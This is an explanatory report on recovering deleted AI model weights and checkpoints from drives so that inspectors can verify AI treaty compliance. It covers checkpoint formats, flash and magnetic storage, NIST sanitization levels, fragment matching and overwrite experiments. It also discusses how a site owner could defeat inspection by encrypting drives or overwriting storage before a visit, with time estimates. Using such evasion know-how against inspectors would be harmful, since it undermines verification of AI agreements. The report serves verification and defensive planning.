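# Forensic recovery of deleted AI model weights and checkpoints from storage media

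## Checkpoints, storage drives and what deletion does

Forensic recovery of deleted AI models means reading deleted model files back from a computing site's storage. Data recovery is long established and has its own official guidance and laboratory literature. The reason for applying it to AI models is newer. An agreement that limits which AI systems anyone may train needs some way to check what a site has done.

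Inspectors may arrive at a data centre days or months after a company or state laboratory has trained a large model there and staff have deleted the files the run saved. The machines and drives are still in their racks, and the inspectors want to know what the site trained. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify a treaty on AI, classes periodic or surprise inspections of data centres as possible today, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Anyone with the right password can delete files between visits.

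### What a training run saves

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it can do. Anyone who has them, along with the matching code and suitable hardware, can run the model. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during or after training. It usually also includes the running figures that the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, keeps for each weight. An interrupted run needs these figures to resume exactly. In the standard case that *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes, they make a full checkpoint about seven times the size of the working weights alone.

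Training runs save checkpoints because machines break. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day period of Meta's Llama 3 training in which 419 unexpected failures stopped the job, about one every three hours. After each failure, a run goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. The Young–Daly formula, a standard rule for balancing that repeated work against the time spent saving, puts the best interval between checkpoints at about √(2CM), where C is the time each save adds to the run and M is the average time between failures. With a failure every three hours and saves that take a minute, the interval is about 19 minutes. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues used the formula for the Swiss model Apertus and settled on a checkpoint every 250 training steps, as described in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed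 University of Artificial Intelligence reports about the same spacing in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an account of six open models. In *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), the company Lablup reports 523 checkpoint events in 55 days on a cluster of 504 AI chips.

Most of these copies are deleted during training. The K2 Team deletes older checkpoints to save space and usually keeps only every 5,000th step. Pre-training of its largest model took 450,000 steps, so if the cluster saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, it would have written about 1,800 and kept about 90. Deletion is therefore routine on a training cluster, and traces of it are not by themselves evidence of concealment. A fragment on a drive could also come from any of hundreds of versions of the same model. An early version still has some value to an investigator. *FALC* (2026), a paper on AI forensics, lists checkpoints as evidence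 of how a model changed during training.

A checkpoint also passes through several places on its way to storage. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) traces the path from the AI chips through the host machine's memory and local drives to a parallel file system, which is storage software that spreads each file over many servers and drives. A single checkpoint can consist of hundreds or thousands of files. Some systems keep the most recent copies only in memory. Han and colleagues hold small, frequent updates in the memory of the machine and its neighbour, and send full copies to remote storage less often. Ordinary memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so inspectors who arrive days later can expect to recover little from it. Local drives keep their data without power, and *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting failed runs, lists them among the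 usual places for checkpoints. Cleaning up the shared storage would not remove the copies on these drives.

The type of drive also matters, and engineers choose it for reasons unrelated to forensics. The Alps supercomputer, where Coles and colleagues worked, has 5 petabytes of fast flash storage and 100 petabytes of hard-drive storage. They moved the training data to flash and sent the checkpoints, which are large sequential writes, to the hard drives. Other copies are stored off-site. The K2 Team uploads finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, so deleting files on the cluster leaves those copies intact, and an inspector can't reach them just by having physical access to the cluster.

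### How a drive holds a bit

A hard drive stores data on spinning disks with a magnetic coating. To write data, the drive applies a magnetic field, and very small regions of the coating turn to line up with it. *A Guide to Understanding Data Remanence in Automated Information Systems* (Goldston, 1991), a US government guide, compares this to the movement of a compass needle. The directions of these regions encode the data. When a computer reuses an address, the drive normally writes the new data to the same spot on the disk, turning the same regions again.

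A flash drive, also called a solid-state drive, stores data as electric charge trapped in tiny cells. The amount of charge changes the voltage at which a cell conducts, and the drive reads the data by testing for that voltage. The drive writes data in whole pages, typically several kilobytes each, but erases it only in whole blocks, which contain hundreds of pages or more. It cannot write new data to a page that already holds data until it has erased the entire block containing that page.

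Erasing a block for every small change would be slow and would wear out the cells. So when a computer overwrites a file on a flash drive, the drive writes the new version to an empty page elsewhere and updates a map kept by its firmware (the flash translation layer). Ordinary read commands no longer reach the old version, but its charge remains in the cells until the drive erases that block. Overwriting a file therefore destroys the old data on a hard drive but may leave it intact on flash.

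### From deletion to destruction

Goldston defines data remanence as "the residual physical representation of data that has been in some way erased". People also use the term more loosely for data that deletion hid but left unaltered. A remnant is any surviving piece of data. How much an inspector can hope to find depends on how thoroughly the owner tried to erase the data.

Ordinary deletion is the least thorough method. The file system removes the directory entry that records where the file is and marks the space as free. Goldston warned in 1991 that removing these pointers generally leaves the contents recoverable with normal diagnostic software. This is still true of hard drives until other data overwrites the file. On flash drives, the operating system often also sends a TRIM command, which tells the drive which addresses no longer hold needed data. The drive may then erase the corresponding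 pages on its own schedule.

Overwriting replaces the old data with harmless data. In *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) judge that it typically hinders recovery even in an advanced laboratory. They are much less confident about flash drives, which have more capacity than the user can access. In their example, a drive contains 1,024 gigabytes but makes only 900 available, and user data may be stored anywhere in the full 1,024. Software that overwrites every visible address can therefore miss data in the hidden capacity. Overwriting also doesn't work on a damaged drive, and large clusters routinely replace failed parts.

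Block erase is a dedicated command that makes the drive electrically reset the cells in its blocks, including those in the hidden capacity that ordinary write commands cannot address. The owner has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the command properly, as Chandramouli and Hibbard note.

Many drives always encrypt the data they store and keep the key on the drive. If the owner destroys every copy of the key, all the data stays on the drive, but nobody can read it without breaking the encryption. NIST calls this cryptographic erase, and it typically takes a fraction of a second. It fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup, and it doesn't protect data written to the drive before encryption was turned on.

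The last option is to destroy the drive itself by melting it, burning it to ash or grinding it to dust. Bending the drive, cutting it or shooting a hole through it is less certain to work, and Chandramouli and Hibbard caution that a laboratory may still be able to read portions of it. Degaussing, which disrupts the data on a magnetic disk with a strong magnetic field, is unlikely to remove anything from a flash drive because flash does not store data magnetically.

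### Clear, Purge and Destroy

NIST calls all of this sanitization, which Chandramouli and Hibbard define as making access to data on a storage medium "infeasible for a given level of effort". The definition is deliberately relative. Their range of effort runs from a person at a keyboard with no special tools, skills or knowledge to state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, which they assume a party such as a nation-state has if it wants the data. Goldston made much the same distinction in 1991 between "keyboard attack" and "laboratory attack".

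Three methods of sanitization follow from that range:

- **Clear** protects against simple recovery through the same interface that the user has. It covers every storage location the user can address and no others. NIST's glossary entry for *clear* carries the same definition from the final text of September 2025.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, and leaves the drive in a potentially reusable state.
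- **Destroy** meets the same laboratory standard and leaves the drive unable to store data again.

On a drive that accepts overwriting, ordinary deletion does not even qualify as Clear, but overwriting with normal write commands does. Block erase and cryptographic erase qualify as Purge, as does overwriting that the drive carries out under a dedicated sanitize command. An inspector who reads "overwritten" in a site's records therefore has to ask which kind of command the staff used.

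NIST wrote these categories for owners who want to keep their data secret from outsiders. In an inspection, the inspector is the outsider, and one backed by a government may well have access to the laboratory techniques that Purge and Destroy are meant to defeat.

### What inspectors might want, and what they are up against

"Recovering a deleted model" can mean three different things. Full recovery means getting back enough correct weights to run the model, which would let inspectors test what it can do. It requires by far the most data, and the storage system has scattered the files containing that data over many drives.

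Matching means showing that surviving data came from a model the inspector already has a copy of. Suppose a company has published a model, or given a copy to a regulator, and denies having trained it at a certain site. A small remnant with the same weights in the same order could contradict the denial. Matching cannot identify a model that nobody outside the site has seen. Training also keeps changing the weights, so a remnant of an earlier checkpoint will resemble the final model but not match it exactly.

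Evidence of erasure is any sign that somebody removed data, whether or not any of that data is still readable. A drive might read as zeros from end to end while its internal counters show years of heavy writing. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each sanitized drive with its serial number, the method, the tool and the date, and inspectors can compare these certificates with the drives in the racks. But because clusters routinely delete checkpoints, evidence of erasure does little to establish what was removed or why.

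In all three cases the site's owner can prepare before the inspectors arrive. The owner chose the storage, perhaps years earlier, and could have picked drives that encrypt everything from the first day. The owner may also know the date of the visit and every recovery method an inspector is likely to try, since the official guidance on defeating those methods is public. The shared storage in Lablup's report holds two pebibytes and accepts at most 250 gigabytes a second, so overwriting all of it once would take about two and a half hours at full speed. Real checkpoint saves averaged 16 percent of that speed, at which the overwrite would take just under 16 hours. A day's notice is enough time for an overwrite at either speed, and destroying an encryption key requires almost no notice.

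The inspectors also have some advantages. They may be able to take drives away and study them in a laboratory for months, and for full recovery they need only one intact copy, while the owner has to deal with every copy. Finding all the copies can be difficult. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organization knows where its information is, and expect one that doesn't to lose control of some of the media that hold it. On a training cluster, the places to check include local drives, shared storage, cloud backups and the shelf where technicians put failed drives.

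## How much surviving data an inspector needs

Inspectors can run a deleted model only if they recover nearly all of its weights, which for a large model means terabytes of data. A few kilobytes can be enough to show that a fragment came from a model they already hold.

### From parameters to terabytes

Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, which are in effect its weights. Most large models run with 2 bytes per weight, so a model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes (TB). A checkpoint that can resume training takes up about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the same model. Han and colleagues break this down into 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight that the AI chips calculate with, 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit master copy of the weight, and 4 bytes for each of two running averages. One average tracks recent gradients, which are the corrections calculated at each training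 step, and the other tracks their squares.

Published checkpoints come close to this. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on the software behind the open Olmo models, lists a checkpoint of 1,863 GiB for 166.7 billion parameters. That is 12 bytes per parameter, because the software doesn't save a 16-bit copy, which it can make by rounding the master copy. MLCommons, an industry group that runs standard AI benchmarks, tests storage systems with a 105 GB checkpoint for 8 billion parameters and a 5.29 TB checkpoint for 405 billion, both about 13 bytes per parameter. Its trillion-parameter checkpoint is 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer data.

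Full recovery takes much less data than a full checkpoint, because either the 16-bit weights (2 TB) or the master copy (4 TB) is enough to run the model. The running averages matter only for further training. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on making checkpoints smaller, warns that a run restarted without them can show large spikes or noisy updates.

Some teams save a copy of the weights separately from the checkpoint they use to resume training. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a report on further training of the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, describes a 923 GB checkpoint for resuming training and about 225 GB of 16-bit weights for running and testing the model. The larger checkpoint goes to a flash drive inside the training machine, so the two copies may well be on different drives. The software also keeps a single copy of the parts of the model that never change and links it into every saved step, so deleting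 one checkpoint leaves those parts in place.

### What a checkpoint file contains

Many published models use a file format called safetensors. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes each file as starting with a short text header that lists every tensor in the file. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as one layer's weight matrix. The header gives each tensor's name, number format, shape and position, and the raw numbers come after the header. Nothing in the raw numbers marks where one tensor ends and the next begins.

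Checkpoints saved during training are more scattered. In the MLCommons benchmark, 1,024 processes save the trillion-parameter checkpoint together, each writing one or more files of hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. Training software may also cut a single matrix into slices and give each to a different chip, as Han and colleagues explain. The slices can then end up in different files, and a small index records where each one belongs.

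If the header or index is gone, inspectors have numbers without names, shapes or boundaries. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in the memory of graphics chips (GPUs), where software stores layers one after another. It concludes that nobody can tell where a tensor starts or ends without information from the computer's main memory. On a drive, inspectors could calculate the size of every matrix from the model's design if it were published. Otherwise, they would have to work out the boundaries from the numbers.

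A header can also survive when the weights do not. It is readable text that takes up only kilobytes, and inspectors can calculate the number of parameters in the file from the tensor shapes it lists. If an agreement limits model size, a set of surviving headers could show that a site had saved a model above the limit, even if inspectors recovered none of the weights.

### Finding weights among other data

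A cluster's drives also hold training text, logs and software, so inspectors first have to find the weights. Unencrypted weights are fairly easy to recognize. The usual 16-bit format, BF16, divides each weight into a sign (1 bit), an exponent that sets its rough size as a power of two (8 bits) and a mantissa that makes the value more precise (7 bits). Most trained weights are small numbers of similar size, so the same few exponents keep recurring.

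Researchers have measured this pattern to compress models without losing data. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) calculated the entropy of each field, which is the average number of bits needed to record a value, given how often each value occurs. The sign and mantissa were close to random, but the exponent needed only about 2.6 of its 8 bits, and only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occurred. In *NeuralZip*, Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026) found exponent entropies of 2.7 to 3.3 bits. *ZipServ* (2026) found that seven exponents covered over 95 percent of the weights in models including Llama 3, and that the common exponents were consecutive numbers.

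A flash page is commonly 16 KB, which holds 8,192 two-byte weights. If the page contains BF16 weights, about 7,800 of them should have one of the seven common exponents. Well-encrypted data looks random, and in random data any seven exponents cover only about 3 percent of the values, or about 224 per page. A single page is therefore enough to tell the two apart.

On most computers the pattern appears in every second byte. That byte holds the sign and seven of the exponent's eight bits, so about eight of its 256 possible values should account for more than 95 percent of weights. The bytes in between look random. In the 32-bit master copy the pattern repeats every four bytes. The optimizer's averages of squared gradients are also 32-bit numbers, but they are never negative, so their sign bits are always zero. A program could search a drive for all of these patterns without any information about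 the model.

These papers measured intact model files, though, and a real drive would produce some false alarms, for example from scientific simulation results, which are also lists of numbers that may be similar in size. Weights in 8-bit formats are harder to spot because they have shorter exponents, although *To Compress or Not?* (2025) found that some exponents are still much more common than others. Compressing a checkpoint removes most of the pattern, and encrypting it removes all of it.

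The pattern is also of little use for identifying which model the weights came from. When Bravo and colleagues used compression tables prepared on one model to compress another with a different design, the files shrank by similar amounts.

### Gaps and errors in a recovered model

A recovered copy will often have gaps or errors. Models still work well with small errors spread over all their weights. People routinely introduce such errors by quantizing models, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits. Bin Adil and Aamir tested a copy of the model Mistral 7B that quantization had reduced to 4.4 GB, about a third of its original size. Its cosine similarity to the original was 0.998. This measure is 1 for two lists of numbers in the same proportions and close to 0 for unrelated lists. However, Murtuza (2026) notes in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* that smaller quantized versions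 of a model are less capable than larger ones.

Errors on a drive vary more in how much they change a weight. A wrong bit in the mantissa changes a weight by at most half its value. A wrong bit at the top of the exponent turns a weight of 0.02 into about 7 × 10³⁶, which would overwhelm every other weight in its layer. Only about 40 exponents normally occur, so inspectors can find the most extreme errors and set those weights to zero, but smaller exponent errors would go unnoticed.

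A missing page removes many neighbouring weights at once. In a matrix with rows of 8,192 weights, a lost 16 KB page could hold exactly one row, which produces one of the layer's outputs. Engineers also remove weights on purpose, a technique called pruning, but they pick weights that matter little, while a damaged drive loses weights regardless of their importance. The success of quantization and pruning therefore doesn't show how many random gaps a model can have and still work, which probably depends on where the gaps fall.

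Inspectors could fill some of the gaps from other copies. Suppose 5 percent of pages are unreadable, at random, in a checkpoint that holds both the 16-bit weights and the master copy. The chance of losing a given weight from both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. For a trillion-parameter model, that cuts the missing weights from 50 billion to 2.5 billion. An earlier checkpoint could supply slightly outdated values for the rest. Real losses would be less random, because a failed drive or an erased flash block destroys many neighbouring pages at once.

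### Matching a fragment to a known model

Matching takes far less data. Based on measurements in *ZipServ*, a BF16 weight carries about 10.6 bits of information, so ten in a row carry about 106 bits. A trillion-parameter model has about 2⁴⁰ places where a run of ten could start, so the chance that ten unrelated weights match the model somewhere is roughly 2⁴⁰ ÷ 2¹⁰⁶, or one in 2⁶⁶. This assumes neighbouring weights are independent, which is nearly right, since Bravo and colleagues saved at most 0.43 bits per exponent by encoding four neighbours together. A 16 KB page holds 8,192 weights, so one intact page is more than enough unless it consists of zeros or some other repeated value.

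An inspector needs a comparison method that works on fragments of a file. Investigators usually identify files by a hash, a short code calculated from the entire contents. Murtuza found that Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, uses the hash as the name of each weight file. But removing a single byte from a file gives a completely different hash, so the hash of a whole file can't identify a piece of it.

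Inspectors can instead divide the known model into 16 KB blocks and hash each one. For 2 TB of weights, this gives about 122 million hashes, which take up 3.9 GB. A company could give a regulator this list without revealing the weights. But the blocks must start at the same points in both copies, and a training cluster that saves the model in slices will divide it differently from the published version. A single wrong bit will also prevent a block from matching.

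Inspectors who have a copy of the weights can search for a fragment at any position in it. They can round a 32-bit fragment to 16 bits before comparing, and they can accept some wrong bits, which matters for data read from partly erased flash.

An exact search will miss a fragment of an earlier checkpoint, but cosine similarity can still find it. Two unrelated stretches of 8,192 weights typically have a similarity within about 0.01 of zero, so even a score of 0.1 would stand out among a trillion possible positions.

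Work on model lineage, which traces which models were built from others, supports this approach. The modelDNA tool takes 32 blocks of 16,384 neighbouring weights from each matrix. At 2 bytes per weight, a block fills two 16 KB pages. Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on public models with documented parents. It picked the right parent for all 13 models they scored and made no false match in 107 wrong pairings. The rounded copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Inspectors would have a harder task because, unlike modelDNA, they would not start with each block's position in the model.

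A match does not show that the site trained the model. If the model is public, staff may have downloaded it. The optimizer's running averages would be better evidence, since people who only run a model have no use for them and developers seldom publish them. If two models were trained from the same parent model, a page that the further training left unchanged will match both.

Inspectors might also use lineage methods to link a model that nobody outside the site has seen to a published model from the same series. Models in a series share a design and training process but differ in size. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, compared more than 110 pairs of open models. For each type of matrix, they took the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each layer, then checked whether this number rose and fell in the same way in both models from the first layer to the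 last. The method separated models of the same series from independently trained ones more clearly than earlier methods did. A sample of each layer might be enough, but inspectors would have to know which layer each piece came from.

Bin Adil and Aamir warn that an owner can defeat direct comparison by reordering or rotating the weights, although some of their other measures still work. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) proposes a lineage score that stays stable when somebody disguises a checkpoint without changing how the model behaves. The score separated modified copies from independently trained models, but according to the paper, a high score does not prove where a model came from.

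### Experiments in rebuilding models from raw data

The experiments that came closest to full recovery started from computer memory. Oygenblik and colleagues built a tool called AiP that takes complete copies of a running computer's main memory and GPU memory. It finds the objects the Python program is using, picks out the model among them and reads each layer's name and shape. It then follows the stored addresses to the raw weights, which are often in GPU memory, and loads them into a working model on the investigator's machine.

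Tests of AiP covered 30 models, with five designs in each of six versions of the TensorFlow and PyTorch software. AiP recovered every weight, and all 30 rebuilt models were exactly as accurate as the originals. The largest had 94.6 million weights, about one ten-thousandth as many as a trillion-parameter model.

AiP worked on memory images of running systems, not on deleted files. It follows memory addresses that exist only while the program is running, and a checkpoint on a drive has no such addresses. AiP also discards tensors that the program has released but not yet overwritten, which are the closest equivalent in memory to deleted data. Its perfect score shows that raw weights are easy to reassemble when their layout is known, but AiP did not measure how often the layout survives deletion.

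A follow-up tool called Zen also recovers the model's code. *Achieving Zen*, which Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, describes tests on seven standard models and 14 customized ones. Zen recovered all 21, including an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and got them running again. Like the earlier tool, it used memory images of running systems rather than deleted files.

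Zen's results show that weights alone may not be enough for full recovery. The team tried to convert the recovered weights and layer structure to ONNX, a standard format for running models, without the recovered code. The conversion failed for 13 of the 14 customized models because ONNX had no definitions for their unusual parts. Inspectors who recover the weights of an unusual model would therefore also need its code. The code is much smaller than the weights, and other copies may exist on developers' computers.

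Zen also identified the standard model behind each customized one without error, but it compared designs and code, not the values of the weights. For example, it traced Llama 3 to Llama 2 and rated their designs 99 percent similar, although Meta trained the two models separately. An inspector can learn from such a match what sort of model a site ran, but not which weights it held.

Murtuza worked with disks as well as memory, on a smaller scale. He installed three programs for running models locally (Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp) on clean Windows and Linux systems and compared complete disk images from before and after. All three programs can use the GGUF model format, whose files begin with those four letters. Searching a whole disk image for those letters can turn up model files in unexpected places, and the file header gives the model's design, parameter count and degree of rounding.

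Small files associated with a model may outlast it. LM Studio can leave folders that identify a model after the user has deleted its weights. Ollama keeps a list of the hashes of each model's files. It normally deletes this list along with the model, but investigators who recovered it could identify a public model without finding any of its weights. Murtuza also ran ten scripted prompts through each program and searched the disk for them. LM Studio had saved all ten, with the model's answers. None of the prompts run in llama.cpp's interactive mode were on the disk.

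The conditions were easier than those of an inspection, because Murtuza left out servers and assumed the owner did not encrypt the disk or shred files. A training cluster has similar small files, such as logs, settings and checkpoint indexes, which a careful owner would also have to find and erase.

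## Experiments on overwritten hard drives

Deleted files are easy to recover from a hard drive until something overwrites them. Experts disagreed for years about whether anyone could recover overwritten files. The answer largely determines how much warning an owner needs to clear a site of recoverable files before an inspection.

### Deleted files that nothing has overwritten

Ordinary deletion removes only the pointers to a file. According to a tutorial from CMRR, a magnetic recording research centre at the University of California San Diego, systems work this way because overwriting the contents would take far longer.

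File carving recovers such contents without a directory. A program reads the drive from the first sector to the last, looking for the bytes that known file types start with. It then copies the data that follows, up to an end marker or for the length implied by the file's header. This suits model files because GGUF files start with a fixed marker and a safetensors header lets the program calculate where the file ends. But simple carving assumes that the file is stored in one continuous run. If the file system has split it, the program copies the first part correctly and then continues into unrelated data.

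Surveillance recorders use their disks much as a training run does, writing large files continuously and deleting the oldest. *Forensic analysis of video data deletion and recovery* (2026) describes how researchers recovered deleted footage from a Honeywell recorder after formatting, after automatic expiry, and after the disk filled up and the recorder started reusing space. In the last case, the recorder had presumably marked the recovered footage as deleted but not yet overwritten it. The researchers did not measure how much footage survives.

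On a busy cluster, new checkpoints soon overwrite deleted ones. A trillion-parameter run that saves 14 TB every 20 minutes writes about 1 petabyte a day, enough to fill storage the size of Lablup's in a little over two days. Few checkpoints from early in the run would survive to its end. The last ones deleted have the best chance of surviving, provided the site doesn't start another large job on the same storage.

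Garfinkel and Shelat examined second-hand hard disks in 2003 and found that only 12, or 9 percent, had no data left, according to *In The Wild Residual Data Research and Privacy* (2016). Almost all the others still held deleted files. A site expecting inspectors would take more care than someone selling an old computer, but its tools may still fail. A common way to clean a drive without disturbing its live files is to fill the free space with one huge file and then delete it. Garfinkel and Malan tested this method on several file systems. It overwrote old file data on the Windows and Mac file systems they tried, but not on three used with Linux, and in one case it missed as much as 60 MB of a 488 MB device.

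### Gutmann's argument

Gutmann's 1996 conference paper, *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory*, did much to popularize the idea that data might be readable even after an overwrite. Gutmann argued that writing to a disk sets the direction of most, but not all, of its magnetic regions. A one written over a zero might therefore produce a signal of about 0.95, and a one written over a one about 1.05, though the drive reads both as one. An examiner with better equipment could record the raw signal, calculate what a perfect recording of the new data would look like, and subtract it to get a faint copy of the old data.

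Gutmann described a second trace at the edges of the track. The write head never follows exactly the same path twice, so a thin strip of old data can survive beside the new. The drive's own head cannot pick out this strip because it averages the signal across the whole track. A magnetic force microscope might detect it, because it maps the field point by point with a tiny magnetic tip. Gutmann concluded that each track holds an image of everything ever written to it, with older layers progressively fainter.

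Gutmann proposed 35 overwrites to defeat such methods. Eight used random data, and the other 27 used patterns designed for the ways that drives of the time encoded bits as magnetic changes. People later treated the full sequence as a standard for every drive, which Gutmann never intended. The newest drives of 1996 used a more complex method, called PRML, in which neighbouring signals overlap and the drive calculates the most likely sequence of bits. Gutmann recommended only "a good scrubbing with random data" for these drives and expected overwritten data to be harder to read than on older ones.

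Even then, there was little evidence that old layers could be read. NBER's *Can Intelligence Agencies Read Overwritten Data?*, an essay on the website of a US economics research organization, followed up Gutmann's references and found nobody who claimed to have read the old data in an overwritten sector. Two published microscope images showed traces of overwritten bits, six in one and eight in the other, but neither set was fully legible. One master's thesis whose title suggested it might be relevant could not be found.

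Gutmann has since played down the danger. In a statement that Kleiman (2005) posted to a security mailing list, Gutmann complained that people used the 35 passes as a "voodoo incantation to banish evil spirits" and said that using all 35 was pointless for any drive. Gutmann still accepted that someone might recover "one or two levels" of old data from a recent drive, but by about 2011 had lowered this to one level and called the task most likely hopeless on any modern drive. In *Magnetic media destruction question*, part of a January 2026 exchange about destroying old disks, Gutmann (2026) wrote that the disks could no longer be put on a laboratory spinning stand and read with an oscilloscope, but admitted having "no idea what the story is with current drives".

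### The experiment of 2008

Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar tested Gutmann's idea in *Overwriting Hard Drive Data* (2008). Wright wrote on the website of SANS, a security training organization, that they did the project because of widespread misconceptions about how many times a drive needs to be overwritten.

Cohen (2012) describes and quotes the work in *The Science of Digital Forensics*. The team looked at the signal left by each of the four possible sequences: a one over a one, a one over a zero, a zero over a one and a zero over a zero. The readings were spread over a range and varied too much from one write to the next to reveal the earlier value. If Gutmann's figures were right, a written one should have given two distinct readings, depending on what was there before.

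The team also tried to recover a known text from a known place on the disk. In the most favourable version, they had overwritten the area with zeros several times before writing the text, so that no older data could interfere. In the realistic version, the disk had seen normal use. Cohen judged the results worse than guessing that every character was a space. The 2008 paper put the chance of recovering any data from a new drive after one overwrite at less than 0.01 percent. For a used drive, it gave a small chance of recovering single bits, but little chance of recovering a whole word.

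Random guessing gets half of all bits right, so Cohen cannot be literally correct in restating the 0.01 percent as the chance of getting any one overwritten bit right. The important measure is how much better than random guessing an examiner can do. If the examiner gets 56 percent of bits right, the chance of getting all eight bits of a byte right is 0.56⁸, or just under 1 percent. For a 16-bit weight it is 0.56¹⁶, about 1 in 10,700. For 16 KB of data, which is 131,072 bits, it is about 1 in 10 to the power of 33,000. A model can still work with small errors in its weights, but here 44 percent of the bits would be wrong, including some in the exponents, and the examiner would not know which bits were wrong.

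The error-correcting code stored with each sector would not help recover overwritten data. When a drive overwrites a sector, it also writes a new code, as Wright points out, so the old code is as hard to read as the old data.

In theory, inspectors with a copy of the model could still test whether the recovered bits agreed with it more often than chance would explain. They could do this without knowing which bits were right. The sign and mantissa bits of BF16 weights are close to random, and 16 KB of weights contains 65,536 of them. An unrelated model would agree with about 32,768, give or take a few hundred. At 56 percent accuracy, the right model would agree with about 36,700, which is far outside the range of chance. If the accuracy were only 50.01 percent, the right model would add about seven agreements, too few to distinguish from chance.

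Nobody appears to have tried matching a known model to overwritten data on a real drive. Drives scramble data and add error-correcting bits before writing, so inspectors would need to know the manufacturer's method to convert the model into the same form. They would also need a reading that stayed aligned with the original data, because one extra or missing bit shifts everything after it.

### Reading a disk with a microscope

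Staying synchronized with the recorded bits was difficult even when the data had not been overwritten. In *Data Reconstruction from a Hard Disk Drive using Magnetic Force Microscopy*, Kanekal (2013) used a drive on which Seagate had repeatedly written a known 256-bit pattern without the usual scrambling and error correction. Kanekal joined microscope images into longer strips, separated the tracks and decoded the signal with software modelled on a drive's electronics.

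Across 18 readings of the pattern, between 5 and 50 percent of the bits were wrong, so the worst readings were no better than guessing. Many errors came from bits that the software had inserted or dropped, and Kanekal expected better timing to help, so the thesis doesn't set a limit on what microscopy can do. It does show how much harder the job had become since 1996. The densest drives Gutmann described had 6,700 tracks per inch, which makes each track nearly 4 micrometres wide. Kanekal's images were at most 2 micrometres high and took in several tracks.

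The small images also make it slow to read a whole disk. One side of a 3.5-inch disk has roughly 5,000 square millimetres of recording surface, which would take 250 million images of 10 by 2 micrometres to cover. At two minutes an image, the fastest rate in Gutmann's paper, one microscope would need about 950 years to image that side. Inspectors might use a microscope to read a few chosen sectors, but not to recover terabytes of weights.

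Other researchers reached the same practical conclusion by asking others in the field. Wei, Grupp and colleagues, who had worked closely with several government agencies, wrote in *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011) that they knew of no public demonstration of bulk recovery from a hard drive overwritten by software. A footnote adds that somebody may have done it in secret. Cohen asked eight online groups of forensic specialists, the largest with more than 5,000 members. The only case offered was a 1985 claim that someone had recovered about 15 percent of the overwritten data from an early type of drive. Cohen's article was not peer reviewed, and such an appeal cannot reach people who work on classified methods.

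No public demonstration seems to have followed. The experiments all used drives far less dense than today's, and higher density should make old traces harder to read. An inspectorate should therefore plan as if one complete overwrite of a hard drive destroys the data it covers.

### What an overwrite misses

An overwrite covers only the addresses that the computer can reach. Disks develop bad spots as they age, and when the drive finds one, it reassigns that address to a spare sector. Later overwrites go to the spare, so the old sector keeps whatever it last held. Wei and colleagues are confident in overwriting except for these retired areas.

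Gutmann noted that some drives can list their retired sectors and allow access to them, using commands that vary by manufacturer. A modern sector typically holds 4,096 bytes, or 2,048 weights of 16 bits each, which is far more than a match requires. A thousand retired sectors would hold only 4 MB, too little for full recovery. Some would also have been retired before the training run, and the drive may have retired others because it could no longer read them.

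Secure Erase, a built-in command that makes the drive overwrite itself, may or may not reach sectors the drive has taken out of use. Kanekal writes that it does. The CMRR tutorial describes it as overwriting all "user accessible records", which would exclude them. Inspectors would have to check this for each drive model.

Drives also hold incoming data briefly in a memory cache. If software overwrites a small file several times in quick succession, the drive may write only the last version to the disk. This makes little difference if one pass is enough, though it mattered when people believed 35 were needed. Format commands are a bigger risk for the owner because they may not overwrite the data. Gutmann found that some drives returned at once from a format command without doing anything, and that most only ran a read test. Site records of staff "formatting" the drives therefore don't show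 that the data is gone.

It is harder to judge whether old data remains on shingled drives, which gain capacity by partly overlapping neighbouring tracks. Because the drive cannot change one track without damaging the next, many shingled drives write new data somewhere else, much as flash drives do, so overwriting a file can leave the old version on the disk. Some also accept TRIM, after which they may return zeros for an address whose old contents are still there, so reading only zeros does not prove that the drive is empty. Overwriting every address replaces most of the old data, but copies may remain in areas that the drive reserves for its own use. However, the overlap leaves no gaps between tracks, so there is even less room for the edge traces that Gutmann described.

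### How much notice an owner needs

A 30 TB hard drive that writes at 270 megabytes a second takes about 31 hours to overwrite completely. Hard drives write more slowly near the centre of the disk, so in practice it takes longer, about 42 hours at an average of 200 megabytes a second. The number of passes affects the time far more, and if Gutmann's 35 passes were necessary, overwriting the drive would take at least 45 days.

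Overwriting more drives doesn't have to take longer, because each storage server can generate zeros and write them to all its drives at once without using the network. A thousand drives holding 30 petabytes could also be overwritten in about 31 hours, so two days' notice would be enough for most sites. If inspectors arrived unannounced and stopped the process after an hour, it would have overwritten only about 3 percent of each drive.

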